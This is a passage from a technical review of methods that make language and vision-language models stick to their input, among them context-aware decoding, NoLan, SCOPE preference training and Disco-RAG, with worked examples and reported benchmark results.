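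Earlier experiments tested parts of this design. Barali and Paudel came closest, varying both the minimum length of a list and whether the document had enough items to fill it, but their cue was an explicit requirement rather than a convention. Han and colleagues inserted paragraph breaks into image descriptions without varying how much the model had left to describe, while Zheng and colleagues cropped the photographs but did not vary the breaks. Varying both the breaks and the cropping in one experiment would give a two-by-two test of paragraph breaks.

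### Giving the input more weight

Some methods try to reduce the influence of the prior without identifying its source. Context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model with and without the input and combines the two probabilities for each token:

new p(y) ∝ p(y | x, t)^(1 + a) / p(y | t)^a

The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As before, x is the input and t is the text so far. The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 leaves the model as it was. In logarithms, apart from the rescaling, the formula becomes

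log p(y | x, t) + a × PMI(y; x | t)

so it exaggerates whatever change the input made to the token's probability.

In the earlier beach example, "surfboard" had a probability of 0.20 without the image and 0.05 with it, while "umbrella" had 0.02 and 0.04. With a = 1, the results before rescaling are

surfboard: 0.05² / 0.20 = 0.0125

umbrella: 0.04² / 0.02 = 0.08

"Umbrella" is now 6.4 times as likely as "surfboard". A much weaker correction would also have reversed the order, since any value of a above about 0.11 is enough.

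The same arithmetic can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The table shows three more invented cases with a = 1.

| Case | Candidate | Without the input | With the input | Result before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior is right | surfboard | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| | door | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| The input is noisy | 2025 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| | 2075 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| The input has no bearing | unchanged | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
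| | larger | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first case, a man is surfing, but spray hides most of his board and makes it look a little like a door. The correction changes the model's output from "surfboard" to "door". In the second, a smudge on a scanned invoice makes 2025 look slightly like 2075. The scan still looks more like 2025, but the correction raises the score for 2075 because that year was so unlikely beforehand.

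Some related methods guard against this by limiting the choice to tokens that are already fairly likely. A cutoff at a tenth of the top token's probability would exclude "door" and "2075" but keep "umbrella" in the beach example.

The last case matters most for discourse conventions. When a model has no earlier scan, the PMI of "unchanged" is close to zero, so the correction does almost nothing. If tubes in the X-ray made the word more likely, the correction would exaggerate that increase. Context-aware decoding can help when the input makes the customary words less likely, but not when it contains no evidence about them. This may be why, in the study by Yang and colleagues, giving the article more weight improved every part of the summaries except the last.

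Duong and colleagues compared context-aware decoding with other methods on Llama 2 7B. It raised an automatic faithfulness score from 46.9 to 52.7 on summaries of medical papers. When the model turned Wikipedia tables into sentences, the score barely changed, at 46.3 compared with 46.4.

### NoLan

Ren and colleagues apply the same formula to images in a method called NoLan. The simpler version uses a = 1. The other version, NoLan-Plus, recalculates a for each token:

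a = 0.8 × (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

Here γ measures how much the image changes the model's predictions, as the average of the two KL divergences, one in each direction, between the predictions with and without the image. The function tanh turns a positive number into one between 0 and 1, so a lies between 0.8 and 1.6 and is larger when the image changes the predictions less. The value of a may not vary much in practice. The average divergences that Ren and colleagues report would give a = 1.45 for LLaVA's right answers and 1.59 for its wrong ones.

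This table shows results for questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so the last column can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Present objects found | Absent objects reported as present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% |
| | NoLan-Plus | 87.0% | 76.1% | 2.1% |
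| InstructBLIP-7B | Ordinary | 80.7% | 79.2% | 17.8% |
| | NoLan-Plus | 85.7% | 74.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 83.7% | 67.9% | 0.5% |
| | NoLan-Plus | 88.6% | 83.7% | 6.4% |

Accuracy rose by about 4 to 5 points for all three models. LLaVA and InstructBLIP reported far fewer absent objects, although InstructBLIP also missed more real ones. But Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the three, reported absent objects much more often with NoLan-Plus, and its accuracy improved only because it also found many more real objects. Without the image, this model probably tends to answer "no", so subtracting its prior makes it answer "yes" more often. Suppressing a prior therefore reduces hallucination only if the prior favours the hallucinated answer.

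Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the prior. With a = 1, the formula doubles the ordinary logits and subtracts the text-only ones. Doubling alone makes sampling less random, which could prevent some mistakes. Ren and colleagues compare NoLan with the ordinary logits, but sampling from doubled logits would be a better control.

NoLan-Plus needs no training and almost no additional memory, but it takes 37% longer to produce each token because the model has to run twice. Some abilities got worse, such as counting objects, where InstructBLIP's score fell from 75.3 to 65.0. On 96 open questions about images, the share of LLaVA's answers that contained a hallucination fell only from 76% to 68%. These tests concern objects and their properties, so they don't show whether NoLan reduces unsupported comparisons or stock endings.

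### Training against unsupported text

An early method addressed the fragments left when training text is cut into pieces. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) put the title of each Wikipedia article before every sentence in it, so that a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" came with the name of the person it was about.

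In one study, researchers continued training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia and measured what share of the names and other specific entities in its output did not appear in the relevant article. With ordinary sampling, the share was 52.4% before this training, 52.5% after training on the text alone, and 34.4% after training with the article's title added to each sentence. But the test measured whether the output agreed with Wikipedia, not whether it followed an input. The titles may also have taught the model to stay on the subject, which would lower the share whether or not its statements were true.

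SCOPE, the method of Duong and colleagues, trains the model directly against unsupported text. It needs a collection of inputs with human-written outputs, such as tables with descriptions. Training has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on half of the collection.
2. For each input in the other half, produce a corrupted output. At each token, the software usually chooses at random between the fine-tuned model, which sees the input, and the original model, which sees only the words written so far.
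3. Apply DPO, with the human output as the preferred answer and the corrupted one as the rejected answer.

For the patient whose table lists only "antibiotics", the fine-tuned model might write "is given", and the original model might continue with "amoxicillin". The corrupted output is fluent and mostly about the right patient, but some of its words come from the prior. The method therefore generates examples of the fault it is meant to correct without manual labeling.

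Duong and colleagues found that taking 40 to 60% of tokens from the original model worked best. If the share is too low, the rejected answer resembles the preferred one so closely that training makes both less likely, and the model begins to repeat itself. The model learns little when the share is too high, because the two answers are then too easy to tell apart.

The table shows automatic faithfulness scores for Llama 2 7B. The scores for summaries and table descriptions come from different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

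| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Context-aware decoding | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 56.3 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| Summaries of medical papers | 46.9 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| Summaries of chat conversations | 80.7 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Descriptions of Wikipedia tables | 46.4 | 46.3 | 51.9 |

People who compared 125 pairs of table descriptions judged SCOPE's more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15.2%, with the rest tied. But with the larger Llama 2 13B, the faithfulness score on restaurant descriptions fell from 93.4 to 91.6 when SCOPE was used.

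SCOPE's summaries of BBC articles also matched the human ones less closely, with a word-overlap score of 27.6 compared with 34.9. That may be partly a good sign, since the human summaries often include information that isn't in the article. Worse writing or a different choice of content could explain part of the difference too.

SCOPE needs extra computation to generate the corrupted outputs and for the additional training, but the finished model runs at normal speed. Unlike context-aware decoding, SCOPE could in principle suppress a customary phrase even when nothing in the input bears on it. If the original model often adds "unchanged" and the human outputs don't, DPO makes the word less likely. But SCOPE would fail on unedited radiology reports, because the preferred outputs would also contain "unchanged". It would need edited reports like those Banerjee and colleagues used for their weighted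 version of DPO. The preferred outputs should also include cases where the phrase is right, as the recordings of people saying "thanks for watching" did for Whisper.

Preference training can cause models to correct their sources, but it can also reduce this tendency. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt their preference pairs so that the faithful summary of a conflicting document was the preferred answer, then repeated the DPO stage. The faithfulness gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

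Changing the prompt was less dependable. An instruction to report the source without adding knowledge, opinion or judgement improved faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points, but made five of the 15 models less faithful. Gemma 3 12B had often repeated a claim and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model became 26.3 points less faithful on one group of safety-related claims. Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason before summarising also widened its gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

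### Using the structure of the source

Knowledge of how texts are organised can also make a model more faithful. *Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses Rhetorical Structure Theory to improve retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a model.

In their example, one passage reports a 12% lower incidence of flu with vitamin D, and another reports no significant overall effect. A model that treats these as separate facts may conclude that vitamin D prevents flu. But the first result applies only under certain conditions, such as in adults with a deficiency during winter. The answer should include those conditions, and to do that the model must recognize how the two passages relate.

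Disco-RAG has a language model build a tree of this kind for each passage. The model then labels how the passages relate to each other, for example by "contrast" or "cause", or marks them as unrelated. It uses these labels and the question to write a plan for the answer, then answers with the passages, trees, relations and plan in its prompt.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on Loong, a set of questions about very long collections of documents. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers from 0 to 100.

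| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.3 |
| Ordinary RAG with a plan | 50.6 |
| Ordinary RAG with linking words such as "however" | 50.4 |
| Disco-RAG without trees | 56.2 |
| Disco-RAG with some relation labels in the trees shuffled | 55.5 |
| Disco-RAG without relations between passages | 57.1 |
| Disco-RAG without a plan | 59.8 |
| Complete Disco-RAG | 62.1 |

A plan or linking words alone added little, so planning alone does not explain the improvement. Shuffling some of the labels reduced the score at least as much as removing the trees, which suggests that the labels' content matters, not just the added prompt length. Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

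The Loong score covers general quality, including clarity and completeness. To measure faithfulness, three students rated summaries of 15 scientific articles on a three-point scale. Disco-RAG averaged 2.53, ordinary RAG 1.67 and human summaries 2.88. The sample is small, but an automatic measure of consistency with the article also rose, from 60.4 to 69.5.

Disco-RAG's plan differs from the research agents' chapter plans because the model writes it after reading the passages. The model can therefore organise the evidence it has, whereas a plan based on the genre may require results that nobody has. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the passages lack something readers expect, such as a study's limitations. The model could still add a heading for it because the genre usually includes one.

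The method also depends on the quality of its trees. Annotators judged only 72% of the sampled trees acceptable, compared with 93% of the plans. The extra model calls increase cost and delay, although the software can prepare the trees before anyone asks a question. The score was still 60.5 when the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B produced the trees, relations and plan, and the 70B model wrote only the answer.
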